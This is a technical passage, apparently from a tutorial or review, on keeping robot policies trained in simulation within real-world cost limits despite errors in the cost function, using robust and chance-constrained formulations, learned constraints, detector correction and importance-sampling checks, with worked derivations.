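The simplest set is a box, in which each error can be anything from $-\delta$ to $\delta$ regardless of the others. The worst case is $+\delta$ everywhere, so the margin for every policy is the earlier worst-case bound, $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a limit of 5 becomes 4. The engineer needs no new algorithm and simply trains to the lower limit. (The worked numbers here and in the following examples are derivations, not published results.)

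A uniform box doesn't help in the earlier delivery robot example, where the fast route had a simulated cost of 2 and a true cost of 20, and the slow route had a cost of 4 in both simulation and reality. As before, any cost limit low enough to exclude the fast route also excludes the slow one.

The box works better if its size varies with the state and action. Training then uses the highest plausible cost, $c_{\text{sim}}(s,a) + \delta(s,a)$, again with an ordinary algorithm. If the engineer allows an error of 0.18 per step in the fast corridor and 0.01 in the slow one, the highest costs are 20 and 5, and the robot takes the slow route. But if the engineer allows an error of only 0.04 in the fast corridor and none in the slow one, the highest costs are 6 and 4. The robot can then take the fast route in half of its runs, and its true cost is 12.

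Errors of scale need the same care. If the engineer assumes that the simulator may miss up to half the events everywhere, every simulated cost doubles in the worst case. The safe, slow route then has a cost of 8 and the dangerous, fast route a cost of 4, so training rejects the safe route and keeps the dangerous one.

### A budget for the errors

A box uncertainty set allows every error to be at its worst at once. *Trading Safety Versus Performance* (Chow, Pavone and colleagues, 2015) instead caps the total error. In the paper, a swarm must get at least one robot to each of several targets before a deadline. Robots that travel faster fail more often, so the policy maximises the chance of success while keeping the expected travel time within the deadline. The constraint cost is travel time, which is uncertain, rather than harm.

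Each error $e(s,a)$ lies between 0 and an upper bound $\bar e(s,a)$, and the errors add up to at most a budget $\Gamma$. With $\Gamma = 0$, the designer trusts the costs completely. With $\Gamma$ equal to the sum of the upper bounds, the set is a box again.

In the worst case, the budget is used up by errors on the pairs the policy visits most. Suppose a policy visits each of 100 pairs once, each error is at most 0.01, and the budget is 0.1, enough for ten pairs to have the maximum error. The margin is then 0.1, a tenth of the margin for the box. If the policy instead visits only ten pairs, ten times each, the margin is 1. Training against a budget therefore favours policies that spread their visits over more pairs.

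Checking every combination of errors could take exponentially many constraints, and Chow and colleagues reduce these to a number that grows only linearly with the size of the problem. The duality theory of linear programs shows why this is possible, since it turns the margin into

$$\min_{\theta \ge 0}\; \Big[\Gamma\theta + \sum_{s,a} \bar e(s,a)\, \max\big(0,\, \rho(s,a) - \theta\big)\Big].$$

The solver has to find only one extra number, $\theta$, and one excess for each pair that the policy visits more than $\theta$ times.

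In the swarm problem, costs are not discounted and each run ends when the robot arrives or fails, so even a uniform box favours short routes as well as lowering the limit. An error of up to 0.01 per step can add 0.5 to the cost of a 50-step route and 2 to the cost of a 200-step route.

A budget that limits how many cost entries can be wrong suits errors with separate causes, such as a few misjudged stretches of road, but not calibration errors. If the map's origin shifts, every hazard moves with it, and a budget of ten wrong entries out of a hundred is far too small.

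### Independent errors and one common offset

To express how errors move together, the engineer can describe them with a covariance matrix $S$, whose entries record the size of each error and how strongly each pair of errors is related. If the errors are Gaussian with an average of zero, a fixed policy keeps the true limit with 95% probability when

$$\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, c_{\text{sim}}(s,a) + \kappa \sqrt{\rho^\top S\, \rho} \;\le\; d, \qquad \kappa = 1.645.$$

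This is a chance constraint, which has to hold with a chosen probability instead of always. Requiring the constraint to hold for every error in the ellipsoid $e^\top S^{-1} e \le \kappa^2$ gives the same margin. The square root in the margin is the length of a vector, so the linear program becomes a second-order cone program, which solvers also handle well.

Suppose the policy spreads its visits evenly over 100 pairs, so that each entry of $\rho$ is 1, and the error at each pair has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel:

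$$1.645 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{100} \approx 0.16.$$

If one miscalibrated sensor causes the same offset at every pair, nothing cancels:

$$1.645 \times 0.01 \times 100 \approx 1.64.$$

The limit of 5 becomes 4.84 if the errors are independent and 3.36 if they come from a shared calibration offset, although the error at any single pair looks the same. An engineer who treats a calibration offset as independent noise will therefore choose a margin ten times too small. A correlation of only 0.1 between any two errors raises the margin from 0.16 to 0.54.

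Assuming independent errors also makes the margin depend on how finely the engineer divides the floor. If the same floor is divided into 10,000 pairs instead of 100 and the errors are kept independent, the margin drops from 0.16 to 0.016, although neither the robot nor the simulator has improved. Errors at neighbouring points on a real floor usually have the same cause, so their covariance should depend on the physical distance between the points.

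The 95% refers to possible errors in the simulated cost, not to runs. If the error in the simulator's map falls in the other 5%, the policy's average cost exceeds the limit for as long as the robot uses that policy. A hundred robots with the same wrong map would all exceed the limit. If each robot has its own sensor offset, about five might.

The expected cost already averages out noise that changes at every visit, but these errors stay the same from visit to visit. Chow and colleagues therefore let the error depend on the state and action but not on the time step.

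### Why the 95% can fail after training

The Gaussian margin works for a policy the engineer picks without looking at the errors. But training tends to pick policies whose costs the simulator underestimates, as in the earlier example of the 200 shortcuts.

Suppose 100 rewarding routes each have a true cost slightly above 5, and each route's simulated cost has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. With a margin of 1.645, each route has about a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, and the training algorithm will find such a route. Reducing this chance to 5% requires a factor $\kappa$ of about 3.3, which lowers the limit to 1.7.

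The smaller factor is legitimate if the Gaussian describes what the engineer believes about the errors after seeing the simulated costs. That belief already accounts for the fact that a route with a suspiciously low simulated cost probably has a higher real one. A standard deviation copied from a sensor's datasheet does not account for this. An offset common to all routes is not a problem, because training cannot exploit an error that affects every route equally. A box or ellipsoid that contains the error is also safe, because its guarantee covers all policies at once.

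### When the distribution is uncertain too

*Constrained Markov decision processes with uncertain costs* (Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser, 2022) addresses cost uncertainty, and Varagapriya's doctoral thesis, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes Under Uncertain Running Costs and Transition Probabilities* (2024), covers it at length. When the transition probabilities are known, the problem becomes a linear program if the set of possible costs has flat sides, a second-order cone program if it is an ellipsoid, and a semidefinite program if it is defined by a semidefinite cone. All three programs are convex, so a solver can find the best policy.

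Other work assumes that the costs or rewards are random but their distribution is only partly known. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, required the constraint to hold with the chosen probability under every distribution that fits the available information. Their model has random rewards and seeks the highest total that the policy reaches with a given confidence, so applying it to a cost limit requires a change of sign. If only the mean and covariance are known, the margin keeps its form, but the factor becomes

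$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the allowed chance of failure. At 5% this is 4.36 instead of 1.645. The worst distribution behind this figure has an offset of 4.36 standard deviations in 5% of cases and a tiny opposite one otherwise. That is not far-fetched for calibration, since a sensor may be nearly perfect until a technician zeroes it with the wrong tool attached.

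Xia, Liu and Lisser (2023), in *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence*, assume that more is known about the true distribution, namely that it lies within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of a reference distribution, which can be Gaussian. By an earlier result that they cite, satisfying the constraint for every such distribution is equivalent to satisfying it with a higher probability under the reference. For a divergence of 0.01, a required probability of 95% becomes 97.5%. An error of 0.14 standard deviations in a Gaussian's mean is enough to produce that divergence.

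Xia, Liu and Chen (2023), in *A dynamical neural network approach for distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision*, let the mean and covariance be uncertain as well. If the mean may be off by one standard deviation, $\kappa$ rises by another 1. The table applies these results to the example with 100 pairs and a limit of 5.

| What the engineer knows about the errors | $\kappa$ at 95% | Limit with independent errors | Limit with a common offset |
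|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.64 | 4.84 | 3.36 |
| Within a divergence of 0.01 of Gaussian | 1.96 | 4.80 | 3.04 |
| Within a divergence of 0.1 of Gaussian | 2.78 | 4.72 | 2.22 |
| Mean and covariance only | 4.36 | 4.56 | 0.64 |
| Mean only to within one standard deviation | 5.36 | 4.46 | None |

The engineer doesn't need to know much about the distribution of the errors if they are independent, but if they share a common offset, allowing for the same uncertainty uses up most or all of the limit.

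This last paper also considers several constraints that must all hold at once. If there are three and the joint probability has to be 95%, each must hold with a probability of 98.3%, which raises $\kappa$ from 4.36 to 7.6. The paper assumes that the constraints' errors are independent, but this makes little difference here, because even under the worst kind of dependence the chance of breaking at least one constraint is at most 5.1%.

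The usual test problem in this literature is machine replacement, and all three distributionally robust papers use a version of it. A factory owner decides at each stage of a machine's life whether to repair it. In the constrained version, the owner must minimise working costs while keeping the cost of lost or inferior production under a limit. Varagapriya's thesis adds queues, advertising budgets and randomly generated problems, and the swarm paper reports numerical experiments. None of this work tests whether a policy stays within its cost limit on a physical robot.

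### Randomising the cost inside a simulator

A robot with continuous joint angles has no finite table of costs, and its policy is usually a neural network. The engineer can still draw cost functions at random during training, as domain randomisation does with physics. Each source of error needs its own parameter:

- **Thresholds.** If the speed limit in the simulator is 3.23 m/s but may be off by 0.05, each draw sets it between 3.18 and 3.28.
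- **Offsets.** Each draw shifts the whole keep-out map by the same few centimetres, or the force threshold by the same few newtons.
- **Missed detections.** Each draw adds up to 5 cm of clearance around an obstacle. The delivery robot that passed 2 cm from a simulated door, and so hit the real handle, would incur a cost in 60% of draws.
- **Contact force.** Each draw multiplies the simulated force by a factor, for example between 1 and 5.

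The force factor can correct an error that randomising the physics could not. In the earlier impact example, a rigid engine reported 100 N instead of 500 N. Multiplying the force by five inside the cost function corrects this without changing the motion. A policy that must stay under 150 N for every factor up to 5 can hit the post at no more than 0.15 m/s, which is the correct limit if the real contact lasts 1 ms.

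However, multiplying by a factor can't correct a simulated cost of zero. If the simulator misses contact with the door handle, multiplying the cost by five still gives zero, so missed detections need extra clearance or some other added cost.

The sampled cost parameters should stay fixed for a whole run, because a real map doesn't shift from one step to the next. The policy shouldn't see them unless the real robot will know them. If the policy reads the same sensor that the cost depends on, its input needs the same offset as the cost.

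### Average, upper tail or worst case

Ordinary domain randomisation limits the average cost. Applied to cost functions, this achieves surprisingly little. If $\psi$ stands for the random parameters of the cost and the policy can't see them, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\psi\, C(\pi; p, c_\psi) = C(\pi; p, \bar c), \qquad \text{where } \bar c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\psi\, c_\psi(s,a).$$

Training on a thousand random cost functions is the same as training on their average. This is a derivation that assumes the motion is the same for every draw. If the errors average to zero, the randomisation gives no protection.

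Thresholds are a partial exception, because averaging over them turns a sudden jump in cost into a gradual rise. With thresholds spread evenly between 3.18 and 3.28 m/s, the average cost per step rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that range. A runner at constant speed with a cost limit of 5 can then go at most 3.185 m/s, which is below the true threshold of 3.21 m/s. The runner trained on the single wrong threshold settled at 3.22 m/s and incurred the maximum cost.

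Stricter constraints apply separately to the draws with high costs. Suppose an engineer is unsure of the cost of the fast corridor and draws ten equally likely cost functions. The fast route has a cost of 2 in seven of them, 8 in two and 20 in one, while the slow route always has a cost of 4. The fast route earns a reward of 100, the slow one earns 60, and the cost limit is 5.

| Constraint | Runs on the fast route | Average reward | Cost if the fast route really costs 20 |
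|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all ten within the limit | 100% | 100 | 20 |
| Nine of the ten within the limit | 25% | 70 | 8 |
| Average of the worst two within the limit | 10% | 64 | 5.6 |
| All ten within the limit | 6.25% | 62.5 | 5 |

The second row is a chance constraint, which does not depend on how bad the tenth cost function is. The third row limits the upper tail, measured by conditional value at risk, which does depend on it. In this example, the resulting policy is almost as safe as the worst-case policy. The choice of cost functions matters more than the choice between these last two constraints. If the engineer had never imagined a cost above 8, the worst-case policy would still take the fast route in a quarter of its runs, and its real cost would be 8.

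A policy can already be trained against the worst case when the dynamics are uncertain. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes R3C, an approach from 2020 that runs separate simulators with different parameters and uses the worst cost among them. Varying the cost function instead would take less computation, because the motion doesn't depend on it. The simulator can log speeds, distances and forces once, then calculate the cost of that run under a hundred cost functions.

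The comparison should use the total cost under each function, not the highest cost at each step. Suppose the map may be shifted left or right, and the robot spends 20 steps in a strip forbidden only under the left shift and 20 in a strip forbidden only under the right shift. Its total cost is 20 under either shift, which meets a limit of 25. Adding up the higher cost at each step gives 40, as if the map had shifted both ways at once. That is safe but needlessly strict, and it repeats the mistake of treating a shared error as a set of independent ones.

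No published study appears to have trained a robot against randomised cost functions and then measured its true cost on hardware. The closest studies each did only part of this. FORGE, the method for assembly tasks, randomised its force threshold and ran on a real arm, but the policy received the threshold as an input so that engineers could adjust it later. Han and Feng allow each environment its own cost function, but they deployed their policies only in new simulations.

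### The price of a larger set

A larger set of possible costs reduces reward, and the Lagrange multiplier from ordinary training gives a first estimate of how much. If training found the best policy and ended with a multiplier of 2.5, lowering the cost limit by 1 reduces reward by at least 2.5. The loss per unit can only grow as the limit falls further.

At some point no policy is left. If the safest policy in the simulator has a cost of $C_{\min}$, the largest uniform error per step that any policy can tolerate is

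$$\delta_{\max} = (1-\gamma)\,(d - C_{\min}).$$

For $C_{\min} = 4$, $d = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.01.

*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* illustrates both effects, although its errors are in the transition probabilities. In a machine replacement problem with seven states, Varagapriya gradually allowed most of the probabilities to deviate further from their observed values. The owner's lowest working cost rose from 85 to 93 at a deviation scale of 0.01 and to 138 at 0.07. At 0.3, no policy could meet the limit. When the uncertainty set also capped the combined deviation in each state at 0.01, a policy with a working cost of about 90 existed even at 0.3. The cap makes the problem solvable in the same way that an ellipsoid gives a lower cost than a box, but it protects the owner only if the combined deviation actually stays within it.

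The engineer can't determine from the simulator how large the set should be. Datasheets, manufacturing tolerances and survey reports give a range for each error, but these ranges cover only the errors that someone has thought of. These sources also rarely show which errors occur together, and in the example with 100 pairs that changed the margin by a factor of ten. Treating errors from the same sensor, map or contact model as fully shared is the cautious choice, but also the most likely to leave no feasible policy.

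Calculating $\delta_{\max}$ before training is therefore worthwhile. For a yes-or-no cost, a value of 0.01 means that the simulator may miss real events on at most 1% of discounted time. If the engineer can't show through measurements that the simulator meets this bound, the options are a more accurate cost function, a safer task or a higher limit, because a different training algorithm won't help.

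## Can the cost function be learned or corrected from real data?

Real data can reveal cost errors that nobody thought to include in an uncertainty set. It can come from demonstrations by a skilled operator who respects the limits, recorded runs that a person has labeled safe or unsafe, or instruments that measure the cost directly.

### Learning a constraint from demonstrations

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) uses a cartoon to illustrate how a constraint can be inferred from an expert's behavior. Two bridges lead to a goal, and a lion occupies the shorter one. The simulator leaves out the lion, so a policy trained there takes the shorter bridge and walks into it. An expert who knows about the lion takes the longer bridge even though it earns less reward, so an observer can infer that something is wrong with the shorter one.

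Inverse constrained reinforcement learning automates this inference. It needs a simulator without the constraint, the reward function and recordings of the expert. It assumes that the expert takes a permitted route $\tau$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta r(\tau))$, where $r(\tau)$ is the route's total reward and a larger $\beta$ means a more skilful expert, and never takes a forbidden one. A network $\zeta(s,a)$ estimates whether an action is permitted (near 1) or forbidden (near 0). Training alternates between two steps:

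1. Train a policy in the simulator with $1-\zeta$ as its cost and a limit close to zero.
2. Raise $\zeta$ where the expert goes more often than this policy, and lower it where the policy goes more often than the expert.

A small penalty keeps the network from forbidding more than it needs to explain the demonstrations.

The method finds a hazard only if the expert gives up reward to avoid it. If crossing the lion's bridge did not increase reward, the policy would avoid it anyway, and the comparison would not reveal the hazard. The method also assumes hard constraints, which the expert never breaks. Under a CMDP with a cost limit of 25, a careful operator may still enter a hazard occasionally, and the method would then treat the hazard as allowed.

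In simulation, Anwar and colleagues forbade a four-legged "ant" to go more than three units backwards, its easier direction. They then gave the constraint learned on this ant to two other robots, an ant with two disabled legs and a simple point-shaped robot. Because both performed as well as experts that knew the true constraint, Anwar and colleagues concluded that learned constraints transfer to other bodies. A rival method matched theirs on the original ant but failed on both new robots. With its constraint, the new robots never broke the true one, but it forbade so much that they earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint. Good results on the original robot are therefore weak evidence that a learned constraint is right.

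The method also needs the expert's reward function in advance. If the expert was pursuing something slightly different, the difference ends up in the learned constraint. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) presents a method that infers both the reward and the constraint from the demonstrations. It first fits one overall reward, then attributes as much of it as possible to the task and treats the rest as the constraint. In one simulated test, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. This method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials with objects that were not in the demonstrations, while the success rate of Anwar and colleagues' method dropped sharply.

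Jang and colleagues also ran a qualitative test of their method on a real Franka arm, which learned to carry a bar-shaped object and then carried a T-shaped one. The demonstrations came from a policy they had trained with a known constraint, so the test doesn't show that the method can discover an unknown one.

### Where failure becomes unavoidable

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that these methods learn a backward reachable tube rather than the failure set. In control theory, the failure set contains the states where failure has already happened, such as a car having hit a tree. The backward reachable tube also includes the states from which failure is inevitable, such as being two metres from the tree at high speed. A driver who avoids trees avoids both kinds of state.

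The paper proves that avoiding the failure set leads to the same best policies as avoiding the tube, which is the set of states from which failure is inevitable. It is therefore impossible to tell from safe demonstrations which of the two the expert was avoiding. With a perfect solver and an expert who visits every safe state, inverse constraint learning recovers the tube. The tube depends on the vehicle's brakes and steering, unlike the failure set, which might be the location of a tree.

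In a simulated test, a car had to drive around a circular obstacle. Qadri and colleagues trained one constraint on an agile car and one on a sluggish car, using about 200 demonstrations for each. Both constraints resembled the tubes computed by a numerical solver. The agile car's tube was barely larger than the obstacle, and the researchers suggest that earlier work missed the effect because it mostly used agile robots. Anwar and colleagues also trained the constraint in their point robot test on position alone, so it couldn't represent a place that is safe at one speed and unsafe at another.

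A braking example shows what goes wrong (it is a derivation, not a published result). Suppose a robot approaches a keep-out line at speed $v$ from a distance $x$ and can brake at up to $a$. Crossing the line is unavoidable if

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} > x.$$

At 2 m/s, a heavy robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop, and a light one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 0.5 m. The true cost for both robots is 1 per step beyond the line and 0 before it.

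A constraint learned from the heavy robot makes the light robot too cautious. One metre from the line, the constraint allows only 1.4 m/s, although the light robot could safely do 2.8 m/s. Using the constraint as a cost also makes the cost limit too strict. If the light robot drives up at 2 m/s and brakes over the last half metre, it spends 1.25 seconds inside the heavy robot's tube. At 20 steps a second, the manoeuvre has a learned cost of 25, which uses up a limit of 25, although its true cost is 0.

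In the other direction, the result depends on how the engineer uses the constraint. A monitor that brakes only once the robot enters the learned set would act at 0.5 m, and the heavy robot would cross the line at 1.7 m/s. A policy trained with the heavy robot's own dynamics would do better, because it would learn that passing 2 m at full speed leads into the forbidden set.

Qadri and colleagues claim that a constraint from a moderately agile robot also makes a less agile one too cautious. This appears to be a mistake. By the paper's own ordering, the less agile robot's tube contains the more agile robot's tube. If the less agile robot starts outside its own tube, it can stay outside indefinitely, so avoiding the smaller tube rules out no additional states. With exact learning and full foresight, over-caution arises only when the constraint comes from a less agile robot, as when a constraint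 from a real robot is used in a simulator whose brakes are better than the real ones.

The paper proposes collecting demonstrations under many different dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. The researchers have not tested this. In the braking example, the overlap is the light robot's tube, so it still forbids the last 0.5 m at 2 m/s. It gets close to the true keep-out line only if at least one demonstrator can stop almost instantly. The overlap also misses any hazard that even one of the learned constraints misses. If each of five constraints has an independent 5% chance of missing a particular hazard, the chance that the overlap misses it is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%.

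Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics, such as position. If the heavy robot's operator sometimes moves it slowly right up to the line, a constraint on position alone will have its boundary in the right place.

### Asking people which runs were unsafe

A person watching a recording can say that the robot touched the door, whether or not it could have stopped. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses such judgements in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The method cuts each recorded run into segments, and an evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The labels are binary because people answer less consistently when asked for a number.

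The difficulty is working out which moment made a segment unsafe. RLSF gives every state in a segment the segment's label and trains a classifier on the result. With unlimited data, the estimated probability that a state and action are safe is

$$\hat p = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often they appear in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if this probability is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

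If the labels are correct, an unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so its learned cost is always 1. A safe state can also get a cost of 1 if it often appears in the same segments as an unsafe state. Suppose a robot always crosses a doormat before it passes a door handle, and it brushes the handle in seven runs out of ten. If each segment is a whole run, the mat appears in seven unsafe segments and three safe ones, so its learned cost is 1 even though it is harmless.

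Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost of any policy is at least as high as its true cost, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The overestimate equals the discounted time the policy spends in safe states wrongly marked as unsafe. It is guaranteed to be zero only when each segment is a single step. Long segments also make the learned cost depend on the dynamics again. If the heavy robot always crosses the line after passing 1 m at 2 m/s, that state appears only in unsafe segments, and its learned cost is 1 even for a robot that could have stopped.

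The proof assumes error-free labels and enough data on every state. If a camera angle hides the door handle and the evaluator misses 60% of the brushes, then with single-step segments $\hat p$ is 0.6 and the learned cost of a brush is 0. If the evaluator misses only 40%, the learned cost is correctly 1. The majority vote completely removes random mistakes below one half and makes them total above it. (This is a derivation.)

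In the experiments, a script computed the labels from the true cost, and Chirra and colleagues leave a test with human evaluators to future work. In 7 of 11 simulated benchmark tasks, RLSF reached roughly 80% of the performance of the best run by an algorithm that knew the cost. Despite the proof, it didn't always meet the cost limit. In one task with a limit of zero, it broke the constraint on 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% for the algorithm that knew the cost.

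Labelling can also be a lot of work. The hardest navigation tasks and the driving tasks needed single-step segments, so labelling a 1,000-step run takes 1,000 judgements. RLSF reduces the work by collecting labels only for runs with enough previously unseen states. This also helps with cost mismatch, because RLSF collects new labels whenever training moves the policy into unfamiliar states.

For the transfer test, the researchers learned a cost function with a simple point-shaped robot and used it to train a four-legged robot, again in simulation.

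| Task for the four-legged robot | True cost function | Transferred cost function |
|---|---|---|
| Circle: reward | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Circle: steps in violation (limit 0) | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal: reward | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal: cost (limit 40) | 40.9 | 37.3 |

The transferred cost worked about as well for safety and somewhat worse for reward, which is consistent with the cost being too high. These results are averages of three training runs, and the two costs in the goal task differ by less than their standard errors. The researchers left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the cost function's input, which was sensible for a cost that depends on where the obstacles are but wouldn't work for a limit on speed or impact.

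### Correcting a detector with known error rates

An accurate instrument, such as a force plate under the table, can measure the cost without inferring it from behaviour or relying on human judgement. Engineers usually can't use the instrument where the robot is deployed, but they can use it during a short calibration period to measure how often the robot's own detector is wrong, and then correct the detector's readings statistically.

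Suppose the true cost $c$ of a step is 0 or 1. The detector misses a real event with probability $m$ and reports a false one with probability $f$. The average recorded cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{\text{rec}} \mid c] = (1-m)\,c + f\,(1-c) = f + (1-m-f)\,c.$$

Solving for $c$ gives the corrected cost

$$\hat c = \frac{c_{\text{rec}} - f}{1-m-f}.$$

A recorded event therefore counts as $(1-f)/(1-m-f)$, which is more than 1 if the detector misses anything, and a step without one counts as $-f/(1-m-f)$. Neither value is a realistic cost for a single step, but their average is the true cost. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) gives this two-outcome formula for rewards, and here it is rewritten for costs. The correction suits a CMDP well because a CMDP limits the average cost.

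Take a run of 1,000 steps with 30 real events, no discounting and a limit of 25. (These numbers are invented.) The detector misses 40% of real events and reports a false one on 0.5% of safe steps. On average it records 18 real events and 4.85 false ones, a total of 22.85, so the policy appears to meet the limit. The correction gives

$$\frac{22.85 - 1{,}000 \times 0.005}{1 - 0.4 - 0.005} = 30.$$

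The correction adds noise. If detection errors are independent, the corrected total for a single run has a standard deviation of 5.8 around the true 30, so it takes about 34 runs to bring the standard error down to 1. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges to the best policy with corrected rewards, but the number of samples it may need grows with $1/(1-m-f)^2$, which is a factor of 2.8 here. When $m + f = 1$, the detector is as likely to report an event on a safe step as on an unsafe one, so no correction is possible.

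The rates also have to be right. The table shows the corrected cost of the same run when the engineer assumes different rates.

| Assumed miss rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (correct) | 0.5% (correct) | 30.0 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 22.5 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 36.1 |
| 40% | 0% | 38.1 |
| 40% | 1% | 21.8 |

Overestimating the false-alarm rate by half a percentage point does as much damage as underestimating the miss rate by 20 points, because nearly all steps are safe and each one can trigger a false alarm. Either error makes an unsafe policy appear to meet the limit. Safe steps are plentiful, and if errors are independent, about 5,000 steps are enough to measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points (one standard error). Measuring the miss rate to within 5 points takes about 100 real events, which the engineer may have to stage.

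Wang and colleagues' basic model assumes the same pair of rates in every state, but the rates may vary. For example, a force sensor that reads low misses slight violations far more often than severe ones. A single correction would also fail for the simulator in the earlier delivery robot example. That simulator recorded about 96% of the true cost under the older policy, but dividing by 0.96 would raise the fast route's cost only from 2 to 2.1, when the true cost was 20. Engineers therefore need separate rates for each region and type of event, measured under the policy they intend to use.

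Wang and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the error rates without a reference instrument, for rewards that are always the same in a given state. Their method estimates the true value from repeated readings of the same state and action. This can work for random errors, but repetition can't reveal a sensor offset or a detector that nearly always misses light brushes.

### Replacing the cost after training

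Suppose one of these methods has produced a better cost function, but the policy is already trained. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, try to avoid starting again by learning separately where the policy goes and what each place costs. Their method, SafeDSR, describes each state and action with a list of numbers, the features $\phi(s,a)$, and predicts the long-run cost as

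$$K(s,a) = M(s,a) \cdot w_c, \qquad M(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big].$$

If each place has its own feature, $M$ is the expected discounted number of visits to each place, much like the occupancy measure, and the weights $w_c$ are the costs of visiting each place. When those costs change, the engineer refits $w_c$ to new cost data and keeps $M$. The agent then picks the action with the highest predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times the predicted cost.

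The researchers tested this in a two-dimensional grid world. They trained an agent with cost cells arranged in a diamond, then changed the arrangement to a square or to an inverted diamond that put costs where the safe path had been. With the square, the agent found suitable paths after the researchers refitted only the reward and cost weights. It also found a feasible path with the inverted diamond, but retuning $\lambda$ and retraining the whole network did not always help in that case. Agents whose features had been pretrained on random positions tended to improve with full retraining, while the others sometimes got worse.

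The evidence for these swaps is mostly pictures of paths, since rewards under different cost layouts are hard to compare. Even without a swap, the method doesn't reliably meet the cost limit. In the three-room test, Girstl and colleagues' table gives an average cost of 26.0 against a limit of 5, or 5.8 if the highest and lowest quarters of the runs are left out. They nevertheless write that the method combined high reward with an average cost below the limit in their tests with several rooms.

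Swapping in new cost weights can correct the cost estimate but may not reveal a better policy, as the delivery robot example shows (this is a derivation). Suppose the policy takes the fast corridor, and new measurements raise its cost per step from 0.02 to 0.20. With exact features, the new weights immediately give the correct cumulative cost of 20 instead of 2. Finding a better policy is harder, because $M$ assumes that the robot follows the old policy after the next action. If the old policy would continue along the slow corridor once inside, entering it has a predicted cost of 4, and the robot will switch. If the old policy would turn around after one step and return to the fast corridor, the predicted cost is 19.7. The slow route's advantage then shrinks from 16 to 0.3, which a small error in $M$ can hide. Girstl and colleagues likewise say that full retraining is generally necessary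 if the policy has to change too much.

The new cost also has to be a weighted sum of the old features. If these locate the robot only to within ten centimetres, no choice of weights can give different costs to a path that brushes a door handle and one that clears it by two centimetres. Nor can the cost depend on contact force unless the features include something that determines it. And if the agent learned $M$ in a simulator, new weights won't correct errors in the simulated motion.

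If a robot trains in simulation, engineers can usually retrain its policy with the new cost, which avoids carrying over behavior learned under the old one. The separation is more useful as a quick check. After every new survey or sensor calibration, engineers can recalculate the current policy's predicted cost in seconds and take the robot out of service if the prediction exceeds the limit. A prediction below the limit is weaker evidence, and certifying the policy still requires real trials.

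## Can real trials certify a policy before it is deployed?

Real trials expose people and equipment to a policy that may be unsafe. Engineers can't skip them, because success on the task is poor evidence of safety. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a robot may still place objects accurately after transfer while exceeding its force limits.

Tangri and Calliess collect safety evidence without running the new policy. Their method, Dejavu, assumes that a baseline policy already operates safely on the real robot. It uses the baseline's runs to bound the real cost of the new policy, which is trained in simulation. The new policy replaces the baseline only if it passes a test.

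### Reweighting the runs of a safe policy

The baseline has to choose its actions partly at random, so that it sometimes does what the candidate would do more often. Each recorded action gets a weight,

$$w(s,a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

which is above 1 if the candidate is more likely to take that action than the baseline. Multiplying the weights of all actions up to step $t$ gives the cumulative weight $w_{0:t}$, and the candidate's expected real cost is

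$$C(\pi_{\text{new}}; p_{\text{real}}, c) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, w_{0:t}\, c_t\Big].$$

This standard technique is called per-decision importance sampling. It needs no model of the robot because the physics is the same under both policies and cancels out of the ratio.

Suppose a delivery robot can take each corner wide or tight. The baseline turns tight 20% of the time and the candidate 30%, and every tight turn has a cost of 1. One recorded run with three corners might look like this. (The worked numbers here and in the following examples are derivations, not published results.)

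| Corner | Action | Weight | Cumulative weight | Recorded cost | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wide | 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Tight | 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 1.31 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 3 | Tight | 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 1.97 | 1 | 1.97 |

The run's cost is 2, but it counts as 3.28 because the candidate would produce such a run more often than the baseline does. Over many runs, the baseline's cost averages 0.6, while the weighted cost averages 0.9, which is the average cost the candidate would incur.

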